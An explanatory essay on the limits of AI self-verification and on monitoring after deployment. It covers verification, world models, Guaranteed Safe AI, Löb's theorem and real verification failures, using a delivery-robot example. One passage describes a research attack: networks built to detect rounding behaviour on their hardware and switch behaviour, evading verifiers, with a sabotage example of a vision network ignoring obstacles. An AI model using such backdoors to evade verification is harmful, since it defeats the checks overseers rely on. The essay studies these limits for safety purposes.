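# Limits of Self-Verification for AI Safety Guarantees, and Monitoring After Deployment

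## What a safety guarantee is, and who checks it

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement, backed by proof or statistical evidence, that the system satisfies a stated safety property whenever certain assumptions hold. Engineers seek such guarantees for robots, vehicles and aircraft, and some AI safety researchers hope to get them for much more general systems. The assumptions cover things such as how well brakes grip, what sensors detect and how people behave. A system can reason correctly from assumptions that are no longer true, which limits what it can establish about its own safety.

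### The delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels along the corridors of an office building. It travels at v = 2 m/s. Its sensor detects obstacles 2 m ahead, its software takes τ = 0.25 s to react, and its brakes slow it at b = 2 m/s². While the software reacts, the robot covers vτ = 0.5 m. Braking to a standstill then takes one second and v²/(2b) = 1 m. The stopping distance is

v²/(2b) + vτ = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 m

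which is less than 2 m, so the robot always stops with half a metre to spare. That is a proof, if a very small one. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a fuller version with a theorem prover, a program that builds mathematical proofs step by step. Their robot may steer along curves and speed up. For a robot that holds its speed while it reacts, their condition reduces to the formula above.

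Now someone mops the corridor. On the wet floor the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², so it needs 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 1 m/s. The proof is still correct that a robot braking at 2 m/s² stops in 1.5 m, but this robot can't brake that hard on a wet floor.

The formula has a symbol for the robot's braking, but it also assumes, without any symbol, that the robot does not speed up while its software reacts and that the obstacle stays where it is. Mitsch and colleagues derive longer conditions that account for both possibilities, the robot speeding up and the obstacle moving. Putting the robot's numbers into those conditions gives the following distances.

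| Situation | Distance needed | Within the 2 m sensor range? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, steady speed, stationary obstacle | 1.50 m | Yes |
| Same, but the robot is accelerating at 1 m/s² when the obstacle comes into range | 1.80 m | Yes |
| Wet floor, steady speed, stationary obstacle | 2.50 m | No |
| Dry floor, steady speed, person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | 2.75 m | No |

The person walking towards the robot is a worse case than the wet floor, and the short formula gives no hint of it.

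### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes as inputs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails.

For the robot, the system is the machine with its software, sensor and brakes. The environment is everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects, including the floor, the obstacles, the people in the corridor and any other software that sends the robot instructions. The specification states precisely what counts as safe behaviour. In this example, the robot must stop before it touches a stationary obstacle.

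A proof can refer to the corridor only through a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. The robot's world model is crude, with a constant rate of braking and an obstacle that does not move, but a crude model is often good enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a research programme for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, notes that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context of use. The robot's model can leave out the colour of the walls, for example, but not the grip of the floor.

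An assumption is a condition on the environment, sensors, hardware, users or data that the guarantee needs but does not itself establish. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) adds that it must be possible for an assumption to turn out false. Its survey of the engineering literature excludes statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing could count as a violation. "The floor is dry" could turn out false, but it is a stronger assumption than the robot needs. Setting the stopping distance to 2 m and solving for the braking deceleration b gives 1.33 m/s², so any floor that allows harder braking than that is sufficient, even if it is damp. Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for the weakest sufficient assumption, and for one that the system can measure while it runs.

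The robot's full guarantee is then conditional. If the robot travels at no more than 2 m/s, reacts within 0.25 s without speeding up, brakes harder than 1.33 m/s², and detects every obstacle at 2 m, and if obstacles stay put, then it stops before contact. Mopping the floor makes one of these conditions false, so the guarantee, though still true, no longer applies to what happens in the corridor.

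A cautious engineer could put the wet-floor figure of 1 m/s² into the formula from the start. The robot would then have to stay below about 1.77 m/s, even on dry floors. The guarantee would cover mopped corridors but still fail on ice.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The robot's guarantee is a worst-case guarantee, which means it covers every situation that meets the assumptions. A probabilistic guarantee bounds how often the system fails. Suppose engineers run 3,000 braking trials in conditions picked at random from those in which the robot will work, and it stops every time. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the probability of it stopping in all 3,000 trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails in fewer than one encounter in a thousand.

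Nobody had to model friction to get that number, which makes the method attractive for systems too complicated to analyse. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists the drawbacks of both kinds of guarantee. Worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems and require assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are easier to obtain, but they can miss rare events and require an assumption about which inputs the system will receive.

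That last assumption can fail badly. Suppose the robot hits the obstacle on every wet floor and on no dry one, and one encounter in 5,000 happens on a wet floor. Its failure rate is 0.02%, and it will more likely than not complete the trials without a failure. In a rainy month, people walk in with wet shoes, and one encounter in ten happens on a wet floor. The failure rate is now 10%, five hundred times higher, although the robot hasn't changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which it operates.

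### Verification, validation, testing, certification and monitoring

People use these terms loosely, and the official definitions for AI are not yet settled. NIST, the US standards institute, published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August and invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The distinctions between the terms are older than AI and fairly clear.

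Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, this involves showing, by analysis, inspection, demonstration or test, that the product satisfies each "shall" statement in its requirements. Formal methods researchers use the word more narrowly, for proof and closely related methods. The stopping-distance calculation is an example of verification. Engineers should do it before the robot's release and repeat it whenever they change the brakes or the software.

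Validation checks whether the specification and the world model are the right ones. For the robot, someone has to go to the building and find out when the cleaners mop, and whether people walk towards the robot or only stand about. An afternoon there would have revealed both of the failing rows in the table, which checking the algebra would not have done. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) states that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the particular use and user. It therefore has to be repeated when the robot moves to another building. Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), the context and conditions of use are part of a system's "intended purpose", which the provider has to state.

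Testing can be used for verification or validation. NIST's outline describes it as measurement by a specified, repeatable procedure. An engineer might drive the robot at a foam block two hundred times and record the gap each time. On the laboratory's dry floor, this helps to verify the robot against its specification. In the customer's corridor, while the floor is still wet from cleaning, the same procedure helps to validate the model. Mitsch and colleagues describe how testing and proof complement each other. Testing uses the real robot on a real floor but shows correct behaviour only in the scenarios tested. A proof covers every possible run of the model but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

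Certification is a decision, at one point in time, that a system meets a standard and may be used. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page describes it as written assurance from an independent body. For the robot, an inspector would read the proof and the test records before the first sale and sign a certificate. The certificate might carry the condition "dry indoor floors only", but the inspector will not be there to check the floor when someone mops the corridor.

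Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system and its surroundings after it has gone into use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any type of measurement as monitoring, which leaves open what to measure. A building manager who logs the robot's collisions is monitoring it, but learns about the wet floor from the first collision. An assumption monitor instead measures the conditions the guarantee depends on. It might estimate the robot's deceleration each time it brakes, and raise an alarm when the figure drops towards 1.33 m/s². An alarm is useful only if it triggers a response, so designers pair the monitor with a fallback, a simpler and trusted mode of operation. For example, the robot could slow to 1 m/s, at which it needs 0.75 m to stop even on the wet floor.

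### Self-verification and external verification

Any of these checks can come from the system itself or from outside it. Self-verification is a system's own check, by proof or by judgement, that it or its output is safe. External verification is a check by a person, program or body whose errors do not come from that system. The source of the errors matters because a second copy of the robot's software, running on a second computer, will repeat every mistake of the first, so its agreement adds very little evidence that the robot is safe.

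An external check can be done by software instead of a person. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and Theorem in which an AI agent writes proofs that pieces of open-source software never crash. The proofs are typically about 600,000 lines long, but people essentially don't need to review them, because an independent proof checker accepts or rejects the agent's work. The validity of a proof therefore hardly depends on the agent's honesty or competence. People still have to trust the checker, the statement that the agent proved, and the model of the processor and operating system on which the software runs.

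The phrase "verify its own safety" conflates three questions: whether the system's reasoning is sound, whether its output is correct, and whether its environment is as assumed. Answering each one requires a quite different kind of work.

Reasoning is sound when each step follows from the ones before by rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. For the robot, this reasoning is the derivation of the stopping distance. A proof checker can confirm the steps without observing the corridor. Whether a system can also prove that its own rules of inference are sound is a harder problem, studied in mathematical logic.

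Correct output is different from correct reasoning, since bad reasoning can produce a right answer. Suppose a programmer gets the formula wrong and the robot computes v²/b − vτ. With its usual numbers this gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 m, which is correct, so a check of that one output would find no fault. At 1 m/s the same formula gives 0.25 m, but the true figure is 0.5 m. Faultless reasoning can also produce a wrong answer. On the wet floor, it produces the output "2 m/s is a safe speed", which is correct according to the model but wrong in the corridor. So anyone who reports that a system has checked its output should also say what the check compared it with.

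The state of the environment is a fact about the world that cannot be derived. This is true for software as well as robots. A software library's environment includes the programs that call it, and Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it and closes it. A proof in the style of OSS-Verify can show that a test program which opens a block, reads once and closes it will never crash, for any input up to 64 MB. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, which the library's rules allow, makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. The proof is valid and the checker was right to accept it, but the proof only covers a caller that reads once.

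A robot can take measurements to learn about its environment, but those measurements depend on further assumptions. For example, it might estimate its braking from the speed of its wheels. If the wheels lock on the wet floor, they stop almost at once while the robot keeps sliding, so the estimate indicates strong braking when there is hardly any. A camera on the corridor wall would show the robot still sliding.

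### How a monitor can go wrong

A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm while the assumptions still hold. For example, a bump in a dry floor distorts one reading, and the robot slows to a crawl unnecessarily. A missed alarm occurs when an assumption fails and the monitor does not report it, as with the locked wheels.

Detection delay is the time between the failure of an assumption and the alarm. At its full speed of 2 m/s, the robot travels two metres further along the wet floor for each second of delay. Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several low readings in a row, but this lengthens the delay. If the monitor can measure the floor only while the robot brakes, even a single reading may come too late. For example, if the robot last braked on dry carpet, the monitor first measures the wet corridor when the robot is already sliding towards the obstacle.

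## Why guarantees depend on assumptions about the environment

The proof that the robot stops in 1.5 m applies to a model, but any collision would happen in a real corridor. Li and colleagues express the connection between the model and the real world in a single line of logic, and most disputes about guarantees for AI concern one term in that line.

### From the model to the corridor

Two of the ingredients belong to the design stage: m is the model, and x is the material that engineers used to build or check it, such as calibration records or training data. The other two belong to the world: w is the real system, and e is the conditions in which it runs. With u standing for all four together, the line reads

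(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and its data satisfy an abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for the whole combination, then the real system in its real surroundings satisfies the operational guarantee G.

For the robot, m is the braking equation, x is the set of brake tests from which the engineers took the figure of 2 m/s², w is the physical robot, and e is the corridor this morning. Ĝ is the claim that the modeled robot stops within 2 m, and G is the claim that the real robot stops before it touches the obstacle. A contains the conditions on grip, reaction time, detection and stationary obstacles. The proof establishes only Ĝ. If someone mops the floor, Ĝ remains true but A becomes false, and then nothing follows about G. The robot won't necessarily crash, since at 1 m/s it can still stop in time, so a month without collisions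 is weak evidence that A held all month.

Because A covers all four ingredients, it can fail even if the corridor doesn't change. Suppose the engineers tested the brakes with new pads. A year later the pads have worn, and the test data no longer describe the robot. It now brakes at 1.2 m/s² on a dry floor, below the 1.33 m/s² it needs.

An engineer could try to prove A as well by adding friction to the model. On a level floor, tyres with friction coefficient μ can slow the robot by at most μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so braking harder than 1.33 m/s² requires μ to be at least about 0.14. The engineer can now prove that the robot brakes this hard, but only by assuming that the floor has enough friction, that the brakes can use it, and that the floor is level. The old model did not include slopes. On a wheelchair ramp that drops one metre in twelve, gravity cancels about 0.8 m/s² of the braking.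 A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² on the flat therefore brakes at about 1.2 m/s² going down, and needs about 2.2 m to stop, even on a dry surface.

The extra modelling was useful because it exposed a hazard and replaced one premise with others that are easier to measure. Somebody still has to measure them, because the friction of a particular floor on a particular morning can't be derived from equations alone. A more detailed theory of friction would need its own measurements, of water depth or tyre rubber.

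### What engineers assume, and what they leave out

To find out which assumptions researchers make, Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (methods for keeping guarantees valid while a system runs). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They then labelled each assumption by subject, giving some more than one label, for a total of 637 labels.

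| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels | Example from the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 53.8% | Braking is constant from start to finish |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Obstacles stay where they are |
| Physical conditions and timing | 18.7% | The software reacts within 0.25 s |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The sensor detects every obstacle at 2 m |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for guarantees of performance or feasibility. That share should be larger for safety, because a robot can't brake for an obstacle it hasn't detected. Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, whom Li and colleagues cite as an exception, proved safety under the explicit assumption that a sensor loses at most a fixed number of readings in any window of a given length. If the delivery robot's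 sensor took twenty readings a second and never lost more than two in any ten, the losses could delay detection by a tenth of a second, during which the robot would travel 20 cm at full speed. The half-metre margin covers that distance, and an engineer can check the assumption against the sensor's log.

Assumptions about neural networks were rarer still, although networks are common in the systems that these papers study. Most papers treat a network as just another smooth function in the model. The few explicit assumptions mostly concern properties that engineers impose during training, such as a Lipschitz bound. This is a number L such that changing the input by d changes the output by at most L × d. If the robot judged distances with a camera and a network, a small L would mean that a faint smudge on the lens could shift the estimate only slightly. The estimate could still be wrong, since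 even a network that outputs "5 m" for every picture has an L of zero. Li and colleagues point out that when papers include so little about the network, nobody can tell afterwards whether it was responsible for a failure.

Many safety guarantees also hold only under stated starting conditions. The robot's proof assumes that any obstacle is at least 2 m away at the start. If someone opens an office door 1 m ahead, the proof does not cover the robot's situation.

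These percentages describe how researchers write, which may differ from how engineers work. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand, and they warn that they may have put some assumptions about sensors or networks under their broadest label, which covers properties of the mathematical representation. They also left out research on human interaction with machines, which probably explains why they found few assumptions about human behaviour. Page limits may explain other omissions. A team may have tested its sensors thoroughly without mentioning it, but a reader who wants to reuse the published guarantee cannot know that.

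### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Nora Ammann, Steve Omohundro and thirteen others, proposes extending this kind of reasoning from robots and aircraft to much more capable AI. The proposal has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

In the formal version, the AI's policy π is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model m gives, for each state of the world and each action, the probabilities of what happens next, or a set of possible probabilities when the exact ones are unknown. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy and a model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, such as above 0.999999.

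Only a separate requirement links that definition to the real world. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. In Li and colleagues' terms, the verifier supplies Ĝ and this requirement serves as A. How well it does so depends on the world model, and the proposal ranks six approaches by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

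| Level | World model | What this might mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A network trained on recordings of past journeys |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A network that predicts what the camera will show next |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Candidate laws of braking, compared with the textbook one |
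| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The braking equation with a range of friction values |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Braking derived from the physics of rubber and floors |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | The robot stops in time whatever the world is like |

The gap between Levels 1 and 3 matters for current systems because learned world models are improving quickly as predictors. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that prediction is not enough for a safety claim, which also needs operating limits, bounds on uncertainty and knowledge of what happens when conditions change. These usually lie outside the learned model. In the robot example, suppose office workers avoid the corridor while it is wet. The robot's records will then contain few collisions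 on wet floors, and a model trained on those records may predict that wet floors are safe. That prediction is accurate while people keep away, but badly wrong about what would happen if they stopped.

Level 4 has a different gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that even a perfect account of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on what human cells are like. Someone has to examine the cells to find out.

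People are the hardest part of most world models. Instead of predicting what they will do, the proposal has the model specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks every one. For the robot, the model might allow a person to walk in any direction at up to 1 m/s. In the worst case, the person walks straight towards the robot, which can stop in time if it keeps below about 1.54 m/s. This caution slows the robot down. If the model has to allow for people running at 3 m/s, the robot's limit drops to about 0.65 m/s, and the deliveries take three times as long as they did at 2 m/s.

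### A guarantee for all possible worlds

No software can guarantee "stop before contact" at Level 5, where a guarantee must hold in every possible world and so needs no assumption about the actual one. In some possible worlds the floor is frictionless or tape covers the sensor, and a moving robot won't stop in time. Staying still isn't a solution either, because in other worlds the robot is on an icy ramp and will slide.

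A specification can be guaranteed without assumptions about the environment only if it concerns something the environment cannot affect. An example is "The software never requests a speed above 2 m/s, whatever the sensor reports." Engineers can prove useful statements like this, but on a steep enough ramp the robot will still go faster than its software requests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise explains that without a world model, a verifier can check how outputs relate to inputs, but not how outcomes do. It therefore suggests using different levels within one system, with Level 5 for components such as sensors and a weaker level for social behaviour.

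Even the statement about requested speeds holds only if the processor runs the program as written. Proving a property for every environment removes e from the schema, but not w.

### When the model is slightly wrong

A less ambitious approach is to admit that the model contains errors and to calculate their effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula for this. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

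(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A robot that makes a decision every quarter of a second takes a thousand steps in just over four minutes. To raise the bound to 99% over that time, the model's error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The bound falls with every step, which is one argument for short deployments with repeated checks.

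The formula multiplies one probability per step, so ε has to bound the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. A bound on the average error rate isn't enough. If a model makes exactly one error in every run of a thousand steps, at a random point, its average error rate is one in a thousand per step, but the chance of a run without errors is zero. If it is instead wrong at every step of one run in a thousand and right in all the others, the average rate is the same, but the chance of a run without errors is 99.9%. An engineer can't tell which case applies without knowing how errors cluster.

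The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because a modelling error does not always cause harm. A slippery patch matters only if the robot has to brake on it. A more serious problem is that engineers estimate ε from past conditions, but it has to hold wherever the policy takes the robot. Suppose the model overestimates the grip of a marble lobby. A program that searches the model for the fastest safe route will then send the robot through the lobby at full speed. An error rate measured on routes that people chose could therefore be far too low for the routes the program chooses.

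### Systems that failed outside their assumptions

Ariane 5 is a standard example, although nobody had formally proved its software correct. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course on its first flight and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss of guidance to specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the unit from Ariane 4 with practically the same software.

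The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes an analysis that found seven variables for which converting a floating-point number to an integer could cause an error. To limit the computer's workload, the engineers protected only four of them. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That judgment was wrong for one of the three, a quantity related to horizontal velocity, because Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed sooner than Ariane 4 did. The conversion was part of a calculation that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. When it failed, the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which had identical software, had already failed in the same way.

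The Board found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The volume of documentation then hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended that. Ground tests with simulated data from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when some crash or messages go missing. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, each with a machine-checked proof, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. In more than eight months of searching, the study found no bugs in the protocols, the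 rules by which the computers coordinate, even though protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

Many of the bugs in the shim layer, like the wet floor, involved a false assumption about the environment. One server was written as if a single call to the operating system would always return a client's whole request, so it crashed when the network delivered a request in pieces. Another system was written as if each message would arrive exactly once, but its network could duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. In a third case, the proof did not cover memory use. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in the code that a tool had generated from the verified program called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed.

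The tool bugs were fewer but in a way more alarming. In one of the three systems, incompatible libraries made the theorem prover crash, and a faulty script then reported that verification had succeeded, so even a program that asserted a falsehood would pass. As for the specifications, Fonseca and colleagues disabled one system's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that their specification had never included that protection. They may be right, but a user who expected the protection would still get wrong results.

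The proofs still had value. They eliminated errors from the part of the code they covered, and the remaining errors were concentrated in a few hundred lines at its edge, which helps in deciding what to test. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, the same researchers counted 12 protocol bugs. They caution against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and the verified ones were research prototypes.

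Many proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but processors round numbers. In exact arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ equals 1. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because rounding removes the added 1. If it subtracts 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ before adding 1, it gets 1. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, warns in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions which ignore this difference are irrelevant to real networks.

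Attila Szász and colleagues turned the difference into an attack in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the network's exact output. The deployed network's output differs slightly, depending on the precision and order of its operations. The researchers built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A saboteur could add the sum above to the robot's vision network and make it ignore obstacles whenever the answer is 0. A proof about exact numbers would not cover that case. These networks were deliberately hostile, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often fail this way. But a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier has to cover the hardware and software that will run it.

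### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Both sides of the dispute accept that proofs are about symbols. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines its guarantees relative to a world model, so it does not claim to prove things about the world directly. The two sides disagree about how much this weakens the guarantees.

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds suggests that the time might be better spent on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to this sort of objection by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those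 beliefs explicit.

The reply succeeds against anyone who would rely on testing alone. The 3,000 braking trials depended on how often the floor would be wet, and a list of 3,000 successes would not reveal that. The reply is less convincing against threat modelling, which also puts assumptions in writing. A formal model does not automatically make its assumptions explicit, either. The robot's formula assumed a level floor but had no symbol for slope, and Li and colleagues found sensing conditions missing from papers whose main purpose was to establish guarantees. A world model makes assumptions easier to find, but someone has to look for them and then find a way to check them in use. Under the proposal, people should be able to audit the models or monitor them at run time, with a trustworthy backup system.

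Hatfield-Dodds also objects that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. This is a good objection to proving things about the network, but much of the proposal avoids that by having the verifier check each output, such as a plan or a program, regardless of how the AI produced it. This is realistic for software, because a proof checker works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the program, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that machine-checked proofs covered. But checking an action in the physical world requires predicting its consequences, which again depends on the world model.

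Much of the world is chaotic or unknown, so the model may never be good enough. The proposal's first answer is that the model can include its own uncertainty, as with the pedestrian who may walk in any direction. Its second argument is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so if such an AI is possible, accurate enough models must be possible too. That inference is weak because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that the AI might choose. Some harms, such as releasing a virus, also require little prediction once they have begun.

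DNA synthesis machines illustrate the remaining question of which properties to prove. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that, as the talk describes it, would require these machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists are far from having a model of the body that could support such a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests a narrower guarantee, that a machine cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences, the proof concerns only text matching and electronics, and needs no biology.

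The guarantee now relies on the list for its biology, so a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed will get through. A list of permitted sequences would stop it, but would also stop researchers from making anything new. As Hatfield-Dodds says, the difficulty has moved, but it now lies with people who can inspect and revise the list, which is better than leaving it in the premises of a theorem about the human body. A list can't handle the same paper's more ambitious examples. One is an AI that would design interventions to stabilise the climate, with proof that they leave the ecosystem unharmed, and its world model would have to include both.

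## Whether a system can prove its own safety

Suppose the world model were perfect, so that every theorem about it also held in the corridor. The robot's software could then prove each movement safe before making it. The robot's safety would still depend on the software's rules of reasoning never leading to a false conclusion. An engineer might want the software to prove that as well, but two theorems of mathematical logic, by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, show that it can't.

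### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can apply. T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if T is consistent and capable of ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. Arithmetic matters because Gödel found a way to encode statements and proofs as numbers, so for any statement P, a sentence about numbers can express "T proves P". Logicians write that sentence as □P.

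To prove its own reasoning sound, T would have to prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for every sentence P. This takes a separate statement for each P because, as Alfred Tarski showed, arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P itself.

The argument uses Gödel's encoding to construct a sentence L that refers to itself. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves L, then P". The argument then assumes that T proves □P → P.

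1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → P, since the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T can check that proof, so it also proves □L. Combined with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in steps 1 and 2 itself, so T proves □L → □P.
4. With the assumption that □P → P, this gives □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L, and hence □L. By step 4, T proves P.

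Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". The statement that T does not prove 0 = 1 is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved that statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because it can prove anything. Suppose it proves both A and not-A. From A it can derive "A or X" for any X, and since not-A rules out A, X follows, even if X is "this system is consistent". If an AI produced a valid proof in T that T is consistent, that would show that T is inconsistent.

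Ordinary software has a similar problem. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) points out that a program that verifies itself may contain an error that makes it wrongly certify itself as correct. The faulty script that Fonseca and colleagues found reported success for any program, so it would have reported success for itself too.

Adding an axiom that T is consistent gives a stronger system that can prove T's consistency, but by Gödel's theorem the stronger system, if consistent, cannot prove its own. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) makes the same argument about generative models that keep expanding, and concludes that they still cannot achieve unrestricted self-verification.

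### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem causes a problem for an AI that replaces itself with a new version. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page.

Suppose the robot's planner takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The robot is considering a new planner that follows the same rule but searches faster. It can't list everything the new planner will do, since the upgrade is meant to avoid that work. It therefore needs a general proof that every action the new planner takes will be safe.

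The old planner can read the new code and prove that its successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that such an action a is safe, it needs □(a is safe) → (a is safe). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The old planner therefore has to examine the actions one by one and can't approve the successor on general grounds. The successor may still be safe, because the obstacle only limits what a planner reasoning in T can prove about another planner reasoning in T.

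The obstacle also applies to provers that give up after a limited number of steps, as real ones do. Andrew Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Let φ be a statement about a number k. If the system proves, for all large k, that φ holds whenever φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ has such a proof for all sufficiently large k. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of the conclusion must be than the proof of the premise, so it is not yet known how large k must be or how soon a practical prover would run into the obstacle.

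The bounded theorem can also be used to show that two programs will cooperate. Suppose a program cooperates in a game if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, finding the proof would make the statement true, so by the theorem a proof exists and both copies cooperate. This works because the statement is about the programs' own choices, which finding a proof can affect, unlike a fact such as whether a floor is dry.

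### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for the old planner to reason in a stronger formal system than its successor. If the old planner's axioms include the claim that proofs in a system T are correct, it can approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can approve only a planner that reasons in a still weaker system. A robot that starts with ten levels of such axioms can therefore replace its planner only ten times.

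Another approach is to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for researchers to work on self-replacing agents, suggests a "fixed meta level" beneath an AI that could otherwise become very powerful. For the robot, the fixed part could be a proof checker that no upgrade may alter. The planner then never has to prove the checker sound, because people have examined it by other means. This rules out full self-modification, which seems a small loss for a delivery robot.

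Other proposals replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) constructs a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities behave like market prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. The reasoner trusts its future conclusions before reaching them, in the sense that even if it now considers a statement unlikely, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95% on the condition that it will later consider it more than 95% likely.

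A reasoner can't trust its own future probabilities exactly. Let φ be the sentence "the future probability of φ will be below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so the reasoner's present probability for φ, conditional on that, should be close to 0. Exact self-trust would require it to be 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the contradiction by limiting precision. Conditional on the future probability being extremely close to 0.5, the present probability is roughly 0.5.

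This result does not provide certainty, and it holds only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. The algorithm in the paper is computable but far too slow to use. Even if a planner is 99.9% confident in each successor, uncertainty can accumulate over a chain of a thousand successors, just as errors in the world model do.

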